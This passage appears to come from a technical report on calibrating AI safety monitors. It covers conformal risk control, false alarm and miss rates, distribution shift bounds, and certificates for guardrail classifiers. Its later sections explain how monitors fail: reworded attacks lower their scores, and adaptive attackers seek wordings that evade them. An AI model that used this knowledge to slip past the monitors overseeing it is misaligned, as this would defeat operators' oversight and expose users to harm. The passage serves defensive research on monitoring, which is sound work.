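1. For each candidate threshold, add up the losses of the n harmful calibration items.
2. Add B, as if the next item had the worst possible loss, and divide by n + 1.
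3. Choose the highest threshold at which the result is at most ε.

With 0/1 losses and 99 items, this allows four misses, as the basic rule does, because (4 + 1) ÷ 100 is 5 percent. On the severity scale of 1, 10 and 100, with 1,000 harmful items and a limit of 0.3 on the mean loss, the observed losses can total at most 200.

The proof starts with a hypothetical operator who knows the new item's loss and picks the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 items is at most ε. That choice does not depend on which item is new, so by symmetry the new item's expected loss is at most ε. The real operator uses the upper bound B in place of the new item's true loss, so the real threshold is the same or lower.

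The last step of the proof requires a monotone loss, meaning one that never falls when the threshold rises. The number of misses qualifies because a higher threshold can only add misses. The share of alarms that are false doesn't qualify because it can rise or fall, depending on how many correct and false alarms the higher threshold removes. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that if the loss is not monotone, the procedure's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum.

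An operator who wants a guarantee for the calibration set at hand can use the method of Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. It limits to δ the chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to a threshold with too high an average loss:

1. For each candidate threshold, calculate an upper bound on the true average loss that holds with probability 1 − δ.
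2. Start at the lowest threshold and raise it for as long as the bound stays below ε.
3. Use the last threshold before the bound reaches ε.

For 0/1 losses, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound. With 99 harmful items, a limit of 5 percent and δ = 0.05, it allows one miss instead of four, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5 percent falls from 44 to about 4 percent. The stronger guarantee also needs about three times as many harmful items before any threshold qualifies:

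| Miss limit | Fewest harmful items, average guarantee | Fewest harmful items, 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

An operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold for months has only one calibration set, so the second guarantee seems the better choice for most monitors. The average guarantee suits someone who recalibrates often with new data, because thresholds that are too high then offset those that are too low. It also leaves less of the permitted miss rate unused. In a test on medical images with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10 percent, *Conformal Risk Control* reports an average miss rate of 9.87 percent over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

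### Testing many thresholds

The method of Bates and colleagues needs no correction for examining many thresholds. Because the loss is monotone, the procedure can end too high only if it passes the threshold where the true average loss is exactly ε. It passes that threshold only if the bound there is wrong, which has probability at most δ.

Without a monotone loss, there may be many separate thresholds where a wrong bound would lead to a bad choice. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, deal with this by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test:

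1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, calculate a p-value: a bound on the chance of seeing an average loss this low if the true average were above the limit.
3. Apply a correction for multiple tests and keep every threshold that passes.
4. Choose any threshold from those that remain. If none do, give no guarantee.

The correction matters because each additional test is another chance to pass a bad threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows that testing N bad thresholds independently at level δ gives a 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ chance of passing at least one. For 100 thresholds at δ = 0.05, that is 99.4 percent. Neighbouring thresholds give similar results, so the chance for a real monitor would be lower, but it could still be well above 5 percent.

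The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each must pass at a level of 0.05 percent. For a miss limit of 5 percent, this requires at least 149 harmful items, compared with 59 for a single threshold. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the need for this extra data. The evaluator tests the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, usually starting with the most cautious, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full δ, because a bad threshold can pass only if the first bad one in the sequence passes.

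The choice of p-value also makes a large difference. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) lists a simple p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality, e^(−2n(ε − observed loss)²) when the observed loss is below ε. If a monitor catches all 99 harmful items and the limit ε is 5 percent, this p-value is 0.61, while the exact binomial p-value is 0.006.

*Learn then Test* is more complicated than necessary for a single threshold and a limit on misses. It is useful when a system has several thresholds, such as a probe that sends uncertain items to a judge, or when the operator wants to limit both misses and false alarms. The operator can also use the same data to pick the threshold with the best detection rate among those that passed the test, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

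### Limiting the worst losses

A limit on the mean loss still permits rare, severe misses. *Conformal Risk Control* left open whether an average guarantee was possible for CVaR. In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula to show that it is. They fix a level t and replace each loss L with t + (L − t)₊/α. The new loss is still monotone, so the operator can apply the three earlier steps to it. Its mean is never below the CVaR of L, so limiting this mean also limits the CVaR.

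Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 harmful items with severities of 1, 10 or 100, and the operator wants CVaR at α = 0.05 to be at most 10. With t = 1, a caught item and a minor miss each count as 1, a serious miss as 181 and a catastrophic one as 1,981. The set may contain, for example, three catastrophic misses and six serious ones, with any number of minor ones. The operator has to choose t without using the calibration losses. Yeh and colleagues suggest choosing the t that gives the most permissive threshold on separate data.

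*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee, at a stated confidence level, for any weighted average of the loss quantiles, including CVaR. The paper applies it to a language model that writes several responses to each prompt. An automated classifier scores the toxicity of each response, and the system keeps only those that score below a threshold. People also rate the responses in the calibration set. The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the responses kept, or zero if the system keeps none and declines to answer.

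For each threshold, Chen and colleagues sort these losses, calculate the weighted average and add a margin for sampling error. For CVaR at 95 percent confidence, the margin is 1.64 standard errors, where

standard error = standard deviation of max(L, q) ÷ (α√n)

and q is the (1 − α)-quantile of the losses. They then raise the threshold until this upper bound reaches the limit. The classifier may disagree with people in any way without breaking the guarantee, because the losses come from the human ratings. A poor classifier does make the system reject more acceptable responses.

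The experiment tested the method on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, using 60 percent of the prompts to choose the threshold and 40 percent to check it. CVaR stayed within the limit at every tail fraction tested (0.5, 0.25 and 0.1). Two alternative versions, built on the DKW and Berk–Jones bounds from the previous section, also met the limits but were more cautious and needed more responses per prompt. However, the experiment used a standard toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and a version of it retrained on a biased sample as the automated classifier.

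The paper's main theorem holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit, although the paper claims guarantees for finite samples. The theorem also assumes a continuous distribution of losses, but most of a monitor's losses are exactly zero. In the experiment, even the smallest tail contained about 600 calibration prompts. With 1,000 harmful items and α = 0.01, the tail would contain only ten, which would make the normal approximation behind the margin hard to trust. The two more cautious versions hold for finite samples, so they seem safer for a monitor with few harmful calibration items.

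### Monitoring a conversation as it unfolds

A monitor that checks a conversation after every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm, as did the probe that Gao tested on cases of ten attempts each. A threshold calibrated on single turns therefore gives no useful guarantee for the whole conversation.

The solution is to treat each conversation as one item and use its highest turn score. With 999 harmless conversations and a false alarm limit of 1 percent, the operator sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of these scores and raises an alarm only above it. By the same symmetry as before, a new harmless conversation has at most a 1 percent chance of triggering an alarm, however strongly its turns depend on each other. The calibration conversations need realistic lengths, because each extra turn is another chance for a false alarm.

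Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. At each step, which can be a token, a stage of reasoning or a turn, a second model estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a fixed threshold. They calibrated the threshold on whole sequences, once with conformal risk control and once with the method of Bates and colleagues.

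They compared these thresholds with the e-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues that tracks the ratio of the likelihood of the scores so far in an unsafe sequence to their likelihood in a safe one. In a safe sequence, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε. Raising an alarm when the ratio reaches 20 would therefore keep the false alarm rate at or below 5 percent for sequences of any length. In practice, a separate classifier for each step has to estimate the ratio, and estimation errors can break the guarantee. A second version sets its alarm level using held-out safe sequences instead.

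| Task | Source of the safety score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 (90% correct) and Mistral-7B (26% correct) | A model trained to check reasoning steps | Single thresholds raised alarms after about half the sequence, earlier than the e-valuators |
| Single responses in the FineHarm data set | A small model trained to detect harm token by token | Single thresholds had the highest detection rate, close to 100% |
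| Conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave | Llama Guard | The second e-valuator had the highest detection rate; Llama Guard's scores kept detection below 80% |

The single thresholds met their false alarm limits on all tasks, but the first e-valuator exceeded its limits of 5 and 10 percent on Mistral's solutions. Detecting problems earlier matters because an alarm at the last turn counts as a detection even if the user already has the harmful answer.

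The quality of the score made more difference than the statistical method. Schirmer and colleagues also tried using Mistral's own confidence in each token as the score, which requires almost no extra computation. With this score, the detection rate near a false alarm limit of 30 percent fell from above 90 percent to around 50 percent. The comparison covered limits from 5 to 50 percent, so the results may not carry over to a service with a million items a day, which might need a limit of 0.1 percent.

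The same calibration can limit misses instead, which the e-valuator cannot do. Schirmer and colleagues report that the miss rate on math problems stayed within its limit, but that low limits led to many false alarms.

### When no threshold meets both limits

A limit on misses sets a maximum threshold, and a limit on false alarms sets a minimum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no threshold meets both limits. The hypothetical monitor described earlier scores 60 percent of harmful items above every harmless item and the other 40 percent like ordinary harmless items. To keep its miss rate at 5 percent, the operator would have to accept false alarms on 87.5 percent of harmless items. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the monitor would miss 40 percent of harmful items.

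In that case, the evaluator should report that no threshold qualifies and give both figures with their confidence bounds. The operator can then decide whether to relax a limit, find a better monitor or add a second stage. The guarantees require limits chosen in advance, so an operator who relaxes a limit after seeing the results needs new calibration data.

It also helps to say whether the problem is the monitor or the amount of data. If the observed error rates already exceed the limits, as in the example, more calibration items are unlikely to help. If the observed rates are within the limits and only the confidence bounds exceed them, more data may be enough. A monitor that misses 6 of 200 harmful items does not qualify for a 5 percent limit at 95 percent confidence, but one that misses 30 of 1,000 does.

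### Guarantees for categories and single items

All these guarantees apply only to averages over items, not to any particular item or category. A monitor with an overall miss rate of 5 percent could still miss every item in a category that makes up 2 percent of the harmful items. It could also miss the same prompt every time someone sends it.

Misses can also occur together. Luo and colleagues point out that an average guarantee may satisfy a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but is less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, whose warnings might all fail at once. A monitor's operator is in the company's position, since one wording that evades the monitor can spread among users within hours. This spread also breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds.

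An operator can get a guarantee for each category by calibrating on each one separately. Each category then needs its own 19 harmful items for an average miss limit of 5 percent, or 999 for a limit of 0.1 percent. Separate thresholds work for features the monitor can observe, such as language. The harm category of a new item is usually unknown, though, so the operator has to apply the lowest category threshold to everything. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that this keeps the average loss in each category within its limit, but the category hardest to detect then determines the false alarm rate for all traffic.

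## Bounding the errors when the inputs change

Every guarantee so far requires new items to come from the same population as the test or calibration set. Real traffic changes, so an operator who wants a bound that still holds after the test has to specify both the kind and the size of change it covers.

### Three kinds of change

If only the base rate changes, and the mix of items within the harmful and harmless classes stays the same, the miss rate and false alarm rate do not change, but precision does. In the million-item service, with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, precision was about 0.9 percent at 100 harmful items a day. With 1,000 harmful items a day of the same kinds, it would be about 8 percent. Scores that were calibrated probabilities are also no longer calibrated. An item that used to have a 1 percent chance of being harmful now has a chance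 of about 9 percent, because the odds have risen tenfold.

All of a monitor's measured rates can change when familiar kinds of input appear in new proportions. Suppose a monitor misses 1 percent of harmful items in English and 6 percent in Arabic. If 80 percent of the harmful test items are in English and the rest are in Arabic, the overall miss rate is 2 percent. If a product launch then makes the two languages equally common among harmful items, the miss rate rises to 3.5 percent. The false alarm rate can change in the same way, and precision depends on both rates. Statisticians call this change in inputs covariate shift if an item with given features is still as likely to be harmful as before.

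Third, the same items can acquire new meanings or labels. Suppose the operator's policy starts to prohibit a kind of fraud advice that it used to allow. If users send 50 such requests a day and the monitor flags none of them, the service has 150 harmful items instead of 100 and 60 misses instead of 10, so the miss rate rises from 10 to 40 percent. Because the texts have not changed, any distance between the old and new inputs is zero, and no bound based on inputs alone can cover the rise. The same thing happens when a harmless word becomes code for a drug, and in both cases the operator can detect the rise only with new labels.

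### How much each uncertainty set allows

An evaluator who reports a worst-case miss rate over an uncertainty set claims that the miss rate will not exceed that figure for any distribution in the set. If a monitor misses 1 percent of harmful items in the test population, its worst-case miss rate depends on the kind of set the evaluator chooses.

If a monitor misses 1 percent of harmful items, and no item becomes more than 10 times as common among harmful items, the miss rate can rise to at most 10 percent. If items can become 100 times as common, the monitor could miss every harmful item, so the bound is uninformative.

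For a Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball, the theorem of Hu and colleagues leaves only two outcomes to consider, missed and caught. If the miss rate goes from e to q, their weights change by factors of q/e and (1 − q)/(1 − e), and the divergence is

KL = q ln(q/e) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − e)).

With e = 0.01 and q = 0.08, the first term is 0.166 and the second is −0.067, for a total of 0.099. A radius of 0.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) thus allows a miss rate of about 8 percent.

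Total variation distance is the smallest share of items that must be replaced to turn one distribution into the other. In the worst case at a distance of 0.05, 5 percent of the items, all of which the monitor caught, are replaced with items it misses, and the miss rate rises from 1 percent to 6 percent.

| Uncertainty set | Highest miss rate, starting from 1% | Highest miss rate, starting from 0.1% |
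|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 10% | 1% |
| Density ratio at most 100 | 100% | 10% |
| KL divergence at most 0.1 | 8% | 3.7% |
| Chi-square divergence at most 0.1 | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Total variation distance at most 0.05 | 6% | 5.1% |

The right-hand column shows how much a better monitor helps. Cutting the miss rate tenfold cuts the density-ratio bound tenfold and roughly halves the KL bound, but it hardly changes the total variation bound, because nearly all of that bound comes from the replaced items.

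These figures assume the miss rate is known exactly, so they leave out sampling error. To bound the miss rate at 5 percent when the density ratio can reach 10, an evaluator needs an upper confidence bound of 0.5 percent on the miss rate in the test population. At 95 percent confidence, that requires testing 598 independent harmful items with no misses.

### Items unlike anything in the test set

A density ratio exists only for items that the test population could have produced. In *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (2025), Almeida, Bravo and colleagues formally require that anything with probability zero in the source data also have probability zero in use. Suppose no harmful item in the test population is written in a particular cipher. If even one in a million harmful items in use is written in that cipher, the harmful traffic lies outside every density-ratio set. It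 also lies outside every KL and chi-square ball, however large the radius, because the divergence is infinite.

Total variation sets can include these new items. Total variation is also an f-divergence, but it grows so slowly with the density ratio that new items have a finite effect. The bound counts every new item as a miss, so it requires no assumption about how the monitor handles them. It does require a limit on their share, and the rest of the harmful traffic must keep its old mix.

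Wasserstein sets include new items if they are close enough to old ones. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which every item may move by at most a distance η. It also uses Lévy–Prokhorov sets, in which every item may move by up to η and a share ρ may move anywhere. With ρ = 0 this is the Wasserstein set, and with η = 0 it is the total variation set.

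Applied to a monitor's scores, the Lévy–Prokhorov bound is

miss rate in use ≤ (share of harmful test items scoring at or below τ + η) + ρ.

To prove the bound, we pair each new harmful item with an old one so that the two scores differ by at most η in all but a share ρ of the pairs. If the monitor misses the new item, either the pair is one of the exceptions or the old item scored no higher than τ + η.

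Suppose τ = 0.5 and 1 percent of harmful items score at or below it, while 2.5 percent score at or below 0.55. With η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.02, the miss rate in use is at most 4.5 percent. A monitor with many harmful items scoring just above the threshold has a higher bound than one with the same original miss rate but none there.

Long and colleagues measure distance between scores, so limiting η already assumes that the monitor will score new items almost as it scored the old ones. But an attack rewritten as a story can look much the same to a human reader and still lower the score from 0.95 to 0.1. Measuring distance between texts would avoid this circularity, but nobody has a tight bound on how far a change in wording can move a large language model's score.

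### Reweighting when the new mix is known

An operator who knows how the mix has changed does not need a worst case. Let w(x) be the density ratio, between use and the test data, of items with features x. Under covariate shift,

expected loss in use = average of w(x) × loss over the test population.

In the language example, English falls from 80 to 50 percent of harmful items and Arabic rises from 20 to 50 percent, so the weights are 0.625 for English and 2.5 for Arabic. The reweighted miss rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 1 percent + 0.2 × 2.5 × 6 percent = 3.5 percent, the same result as before.

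The cost is precision, because a few items with large weights dominate the average. A common measure is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted items that would give the same sampling error. With 1,000 harmful items, 800 in English and 200 in Arabic, it is 640. If only ten of the 1,000 were in Arabic, those ten would each need a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be about 40. For large samples n_eff is close to n ÷ (1 + D), where D is the chi-square divergence between the new and old mix, so a shift with D = 1 costs half the sample.

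The formula for effective sample size doesn't account for kinds of inputs missing from the sample. If the sample contains no Arabic items, every weight is equal and the effective sample size equals the actual sample size.

Almeida and colleagues compare two ways to turn the weights into a guarantee. One is rejection sampling, from earlier work, which keeps each item with probability w(x)/B, where B is an upper bound on the weights. The remaining items are a true sample of the new mix, so every earlier method applies, including the exact binomial bound. But on average only n/B items remain, which is 400 of the 1,000 in the milder language example and 20 in the extreme one.

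Almeida and colleagues' own method keeps all the items and weights the losses instead. The weighted losses range from 0 to B, so the binomial bound no longer applies. They use a test that, like the e-valuator, tracks a gambler's capital. The gambler starts with 1 and bets, item by item, that the weighted loss will be below the limit. If the capital reaches 20, the operator can accept the threshold with 95 percent confidence. The items have to come in random order, because a run of easy items at the start could push the capital to 20 before the hard ones appear.

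In a synthetic fraud detection task with a limit on false alarms, the weighted method missed less fraud than rejection sampling while staying within the limit. It was also less conservative on an image task where the covariate shift assumption might not hold.

A miss rate is computed only over harmful items, but a density ratio w(x) estimated from all traffic describes how common the features are among all items, most of which are harmless. The correct weight among harmful items is w(x) × (old base rate ÷ new base rate). The operator usually doesn't know the new base rate. Under covariate shift, the operator can estimate it from the weights of the harmful test items, but that assumption is doubtful when the test set is half harmful by design. An ambiguous request that is an attack half the time in such a test set may be innocent 99.9 percent of the time in real traffic.

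Estimating the ratio weakens the guarantee further. The usual method is to train a classifier to tell test items from current traffic and convert its predictions into weights. For losses between 0 and 1, the error in the expected loss can be as large as the total variation distance between the true new mix and the mix that the estimated weights imply. Even an error of 0.05 is five times a miss rate of 1 percent. At a base rate of 0.01 percent, a sample of 10,000 unlabelled items contains about one harmful item, so that classifier mostly learns how harmless traffic has changed.

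Known weights therefore work best for a few coarse features, such as language or product, whose shares among harmful items an operator can count. For finer features, estimated weights look useful as a correction but not as the basis for a guarantee.

### Thresholds with an allowance for change

A conformal threshold can allow for shift. The operator finds the test miss rate that would rise to the desired limit under the worst shift in the set, and calibrates the threshold to that stricter rate. Long and colleagues credit Cauchois and colleagues with developing such a method for f-divergence balls. The table shows the stricter rate for a final limit of 5 percent.

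| Allowance | Miss rate to calibrate to | Fewest harmful items, average guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 19 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.02 | 3% | 33 |
| Density ratio at most 10 | 0.5% | 199 |
| KL divergence at most 0.1 | 0.27% | About 370 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.05 | Impossible | None |

For a Lévy–Prokhorov set, the operator subtracts ρ from the limit, calibrates the threshold to this reduced limit, and then lowers the threshold by η. With 999 harmful items, a limit of 5 percent, ρ = 0.02 and η = 0.05, the threshold is the 30th-lowest score minus 0.05, instead of the 50th-lowest score.

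The last row of the table applies to any limit. Once the share of entirely new items reaches the permitted miss rate, only a monitor that flags every item can guarantee a miss rate within the limit. For a limit of 0.1 percent, one new kind of attack among 100 harmful items is already too many.

### A test on corrupted images

Long and colleagues tested several such allowances on image classification, where the system outputs a set of labels that should include the correct one at least 90 percent of the time. Leaving out the correct label corresponds to a miss. They calibrated on 1,000 clean photographs and tested on 49,000 others with added noise, motion blur or fog at five levels of severity. Ordinary conformal prediction, which makes no allowance, included the correct label 87 percent of the time under the mildest noise and 50 percent under the strongest.

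The conformal methods allow for the limited calibration data by choosing a more extreme rank among the calibration scores. The Wasserstein methods, from distributionally robust optimization, instead add a fixed margin to the score. The table compares the methods under mild motion blur over 200 random calibration sets. All except the two marked "average" are designed to reach 90 percent coverage on at least 90 percent of calibration sets.

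| Method | Allowance for shift | Average coverage | Calibration sets that reach 90% | Median number of labels | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, average | None | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Conformal, average | Lévy–Prokhorov | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Conformal | Lévy–Prokhorov | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Wasserstein | Lévy–Prokhorov | 96.7% | 98.0% | 10.7 | 34% |
| Conformal | Wasserstein | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3.0% |
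| Wasserstein | Wasserstein | 91.8% | 73.0% | 2.7 | 3.5% |

The last column is the share of trials in which the system output all 1,000 labels. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so when the calibrated threshold is already near 1, adding a margin pushes it above 1 and every label qualifies. A monitor with the same problem would raise an alarm on every item. Such a trial counts as a complete success under coverage, so a reader who saw only the coverage column would rank the worst method first.

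The two average methods differ only in that one includes an allowance, and that one reaches its 90 percent target. This is partly because Long and colleagues chose η and ρ so that it would do so at the mildest severity. Stronger corruption is a better test. The conformal method with the Lévy–Prokhorov allowance kept its guarantee at the two mildest levels of all three corruptions, but lost it at stronger levels. The Wasserstein version declined more slowly, but only because it gave uninformative answers.

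The margin in the Wasserstein methods was also chosen rather than proven. Proving it requires a lower limit on the density of the scores, which nobody knows in practice. For monitors with scores between 0 and 1, the conformal methods therefore seem preferable, with most of the allowance in ρ because the number of labels grew much faster with η.

Results were different when the score had no upper limit. Long and colleagues predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later, calibrating on vehicles driving straight and testing on vehicles that turned. Without an allowance for this change, the predicted circle contained the vehicle 67 percent of the time instead of 90. Methods that allowed for it raised coverage to between 90.5 and 96.9 percent, but increased the radius from 20 metres to between 30 and 37. No method gave an unlimited circle, though a radius of 37 metres may be too large to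 help a driver much.

### Choosing the radius

Every bound of this kind depends on a radius that the original test data cannot provide. Long and colleagues list estimating this radius, and accounting for the estimation error in the guarantee, as an open problem.

An operator can estimate a bound from past shifts by labeling a sample of harmful items each month and calculating how much each category's share has grown since the previous month. If no category has ever grown more than fourfold, there is some support for a maximum density ratio of 4, and a larger value leaves room for a worse month than any so far. This method misses categories that nobody has named, and a year of small shifts is weak evidence about how much the next popular jailbreak will change the inputs.

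The size of a shift can also be a poor guide to its effect on errors. In the driving data, the 90th-percentile error was almost the same in Boston (23.9 metres) and Singapore (23.7 metres), but it rose from 20.2 metres for driving straight to 29.7 metres for turning. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Many changes to the pole and to gravity produced movements very unlike those in training, yet the controller still kept the pole upright. An operator should therefore measure past shifts in the features or scores that affect errors, not in the inputs generally.

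People who know the product can debate the numbers in a named scenario, but few could say whether a shift of 0.1 nats is too large. If a launch could raise Arabic from 2 to 20 percent of harmful items, the density ratio is 10. If a jailbreak that makes up 0.5 percent of the test set could spread to half of all attacks, the ratio is 100.

Instead of choosing a radius, the evaluator can report the largest one at which the monitor still meets its limit. For a test miss rate of 1 percent and a limit of 5 percent, this is a density ratio of 5, a total variation distance of 0.04 or a KL divergence of 0.041. The certificate α* of Li and colleagues applies the same idea to subpopulations. However, when losses are 0/1 and the shift can reweight inputs freely, these figures only restate the miss rate. They add information only if the evaluator restricts the shift to named categories or uses the scores,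 as the Lévy–Prokhorov bound does.

In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues let the radius depend on the item. They find the training items whose internal representations are similar to a new item's and build a KL ball around those items' class frequencies. The radius is ln(1/α) ÷ (number of similar items), where α is a plausibility level and each similar item counts in proportion to its closeness. Applied to misses with α = 0.05, the method would allow a miss rate of up to 1 percent for an item with 300 similar items and up to 63 percent for an item with three, if all the similar items were caught.

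Their ball measures the divergence from the estimate to the candidate distribution, the reverse of the KL ball above. With a radius of 0.1, a rate of 1 percent can rise to about 13 percent in this direction, instead of 8 percent. The ball also allows outcomes that never occurred in the data, so three caught items do not rule out misses. But the radius reflects how much data there is near an item, not how far the population might move, so an attack whose representation is close to those of familiar harmless items would get a small radius.

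Lin and colleagues do without a radius. Their monitor predicts whether a small race car will collide, and it uses adaptive conformal prediction, a method by Gibbs and Candès that corrects itself after every error. For a monitor's misses it would work as follows. The operator keeps a working limit δₜ, starting at the target of 5 percent, and updates it after each harmful item:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(0.05 − eₜ),

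where eₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working limit by 0.95 points and a catch raises it by 0.05 points, so the two balance when one harmful item in 20 is missed. The average miss rate over T harmful items is then within 0.96 ÷ (0.01 × T) of the target, whatever the inputs do. After 1,000 harmful items the margin is 9.6 points, and after 10,000 it is about 1 point.

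This guarantee covers only the long-run average. The monitor could miss every attack on Monday and still meet the guarantee by raising alarms on everything on Tuesday. The guarantee also requires the operator to learn about each miss soon afterwards. A car's sensors show within seconds whether a collision happened, but an operator may never discover that the monitor missed a request for help with a weapon.

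### Distributions with a known mean and covariance

An uncertainty set can also contain every distribution that shares certain summary statistics with the test data. If only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a loss are known, the highest possible CVaR is

μ + σ√((1 − α)/α).

At α = 0.05 this is 4.36 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.06 for a normal distribution. The worst case is a distribution with 5 percent of the probability on one high loss and the rest on one low loss.

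For a linear probe, a related inequality limits the miss rate to at most 1/(1 + k²) when the mean score of harmful items is k standard deviations above the threshold. At k = 3 the bound is 10 percent, while normally distributed scores would give a miss rate of 0.13 percent. An operator who wants a bound of 1 percent without assuming how the scores are distributed needs a gap of almost ten standard deviations.

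*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) extends this approach from a single score to a whole neural network. The method fixes the mean and covariance of the inputs and replaces each neuron's activation function with quadratic inequalities that the function always satisfies. It then solves a convex optimization problem to check whether the worst-case CVaR of the output stays within its limit.

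Kishida tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits with 64 inputs and 32 hidden neurons. Six artificial families of inputs each had the same mean and covariance as real images of the digit 6. The margin is the score for 6 minus the highest score for any other digit, so a negative margin is an error.

| Input distribution | Share classified correctly | Average margin | Average of the worst 20% of margins |
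|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Normal | 100% | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Power law | 97.3% | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| Lognormal | 98.6% | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Weibull | 98.5% | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Student's t | 94.3% | 5.8 | −0.1 |

Only Student's t distribution, which has heavy tails, has a negative tail margin, so distributions with the same mean and covariance can differ considerably in the tail. The negative value is a little surprising because the method is meant to cover every distribution in the set. It may be negative because the condition compares the digit 6 with each of the other digits separately, while the margin uses whichever digit scores highest.

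The approach has two drawbacks for language models. The matrices in the optimization problem have about as many rows as the network has neurons. The digit classifier had 97, but a large model would have too many for the problem to be manageable. Also, a new type of attack would probably change the mean, so the new input distribution would fall outside the set.

### Regions of representation space

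In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) try to prove that a monitor catches everything in a region, however the traffic is distributed within it. Their monitors are guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs. They trained three to detect toxic text, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and calculates the score from a weighted sum of those numbers.

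The proof covers only that last step. Kezins and colleagues draw a box around the representations of 10,000 known toxic texts and rotate it to fit them closely. The score rises with the weighted sum, so its lowest value in the box is at the corner with the lower end of each coordinate that has a positive weight and the upper end of each that has a negative weight. If the score at that corner is above the threshold, every text whose representation falls in the box triggers an alarm.

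No box passed for any of the three monitors, even when Kezins and colleagues divided the texts into clusters and drew a separate box around each. This is weaker evidence of hidden flaws than it may seem. Some of the toxic texts that define the region already had scores between 0.002 and 0.07, far below the thresholds, and a box that contains a known miss can't pass. A box in many dimensions also contains a lot of empty space, and they can't tell whether any real text produces the failing corner.

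They then replaced the boxes with Gaussian distributions fitted to the same representations and calculated how much of the fitted distribution scores above a threshold. They did this for two thresholds, one that balances the two error rates and a cautious one low enough to catch every toxic text in a small test set of 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts. The false alarm rates below follow from the published precision and detection rates.

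| Monitor and threshold | Share of fitted distribution above threshold | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 55% | 0.93 | 6% |
| BERT, cautious | 100% | 0.63 | 59% |
| GPT-2, balanced | 90% | 0.77 | 25% |
| GPT-2, cautious | 98% | 0.55 | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 80% | 0.97 | 3% |

BERT's complete certificate comes with false alarms on 59 percent of harmless texts, which no service could accept. The problem looks smaller in the precision figures because half the test set is toxic.

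The certificates also don't match the test results. Llama-3.1-8B caught every toxic text in the test set with only three false alarms, yet its certificate covers just 80 percent, while GPT-2's covers 90 percent despite far more errors. A likely reason is that the Gaussian model fits Llama's representations poorly. They have too many dimensions for a full Gaussian model, so Kezins and colleagues had to ignore correlations between dimensions. These certificates describe the fitted distribution, so a poor fit makes them less reliable.

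The proofs do not cover the part of the monitor that turns text into a representation, or types of harm missing from the 10,000 texts. They cover a new attack if its representation falls in the same region as those of known attacks, but successful attacks work because their representations fall outside that region.

### Why an adaptive attacker defeats small sets

An uncertainty set meant for drifting traffic may be too small to cover an attacker who finds a kind of request that the monitor misses and sends only that kind. If such requests make up 0.1 percent of the harmful test items, the new distribution has a density ratio of 1,000, a KL divergence of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 and a total variation distance of 0.999. The sets considered above stopped at 100, 0.1 and 0.05, respectively. If the test set has no similar requests, no finite limit on the density ratio or KL divergence is large enough to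 cover the attack.

Enlarging the set of input distributions to cover an attacker who sends only items the monitor misses does not help. The worst-case miss rate is then 100 percent unless the monitor misses nothing, and a threshold that guarantees no misses raises an alarm on every item.

The proofs also assume that the new distribution is fixed first and that the calibration set is then drawn independently of it, but an attacker chooses inputs after the operator has set the threshold, and in response to it. If the operator adds the new wording to the calibration set and lowers the threshold, the attacker looks for another wording, so each recalibration is based on attacks that people have already stopped using.

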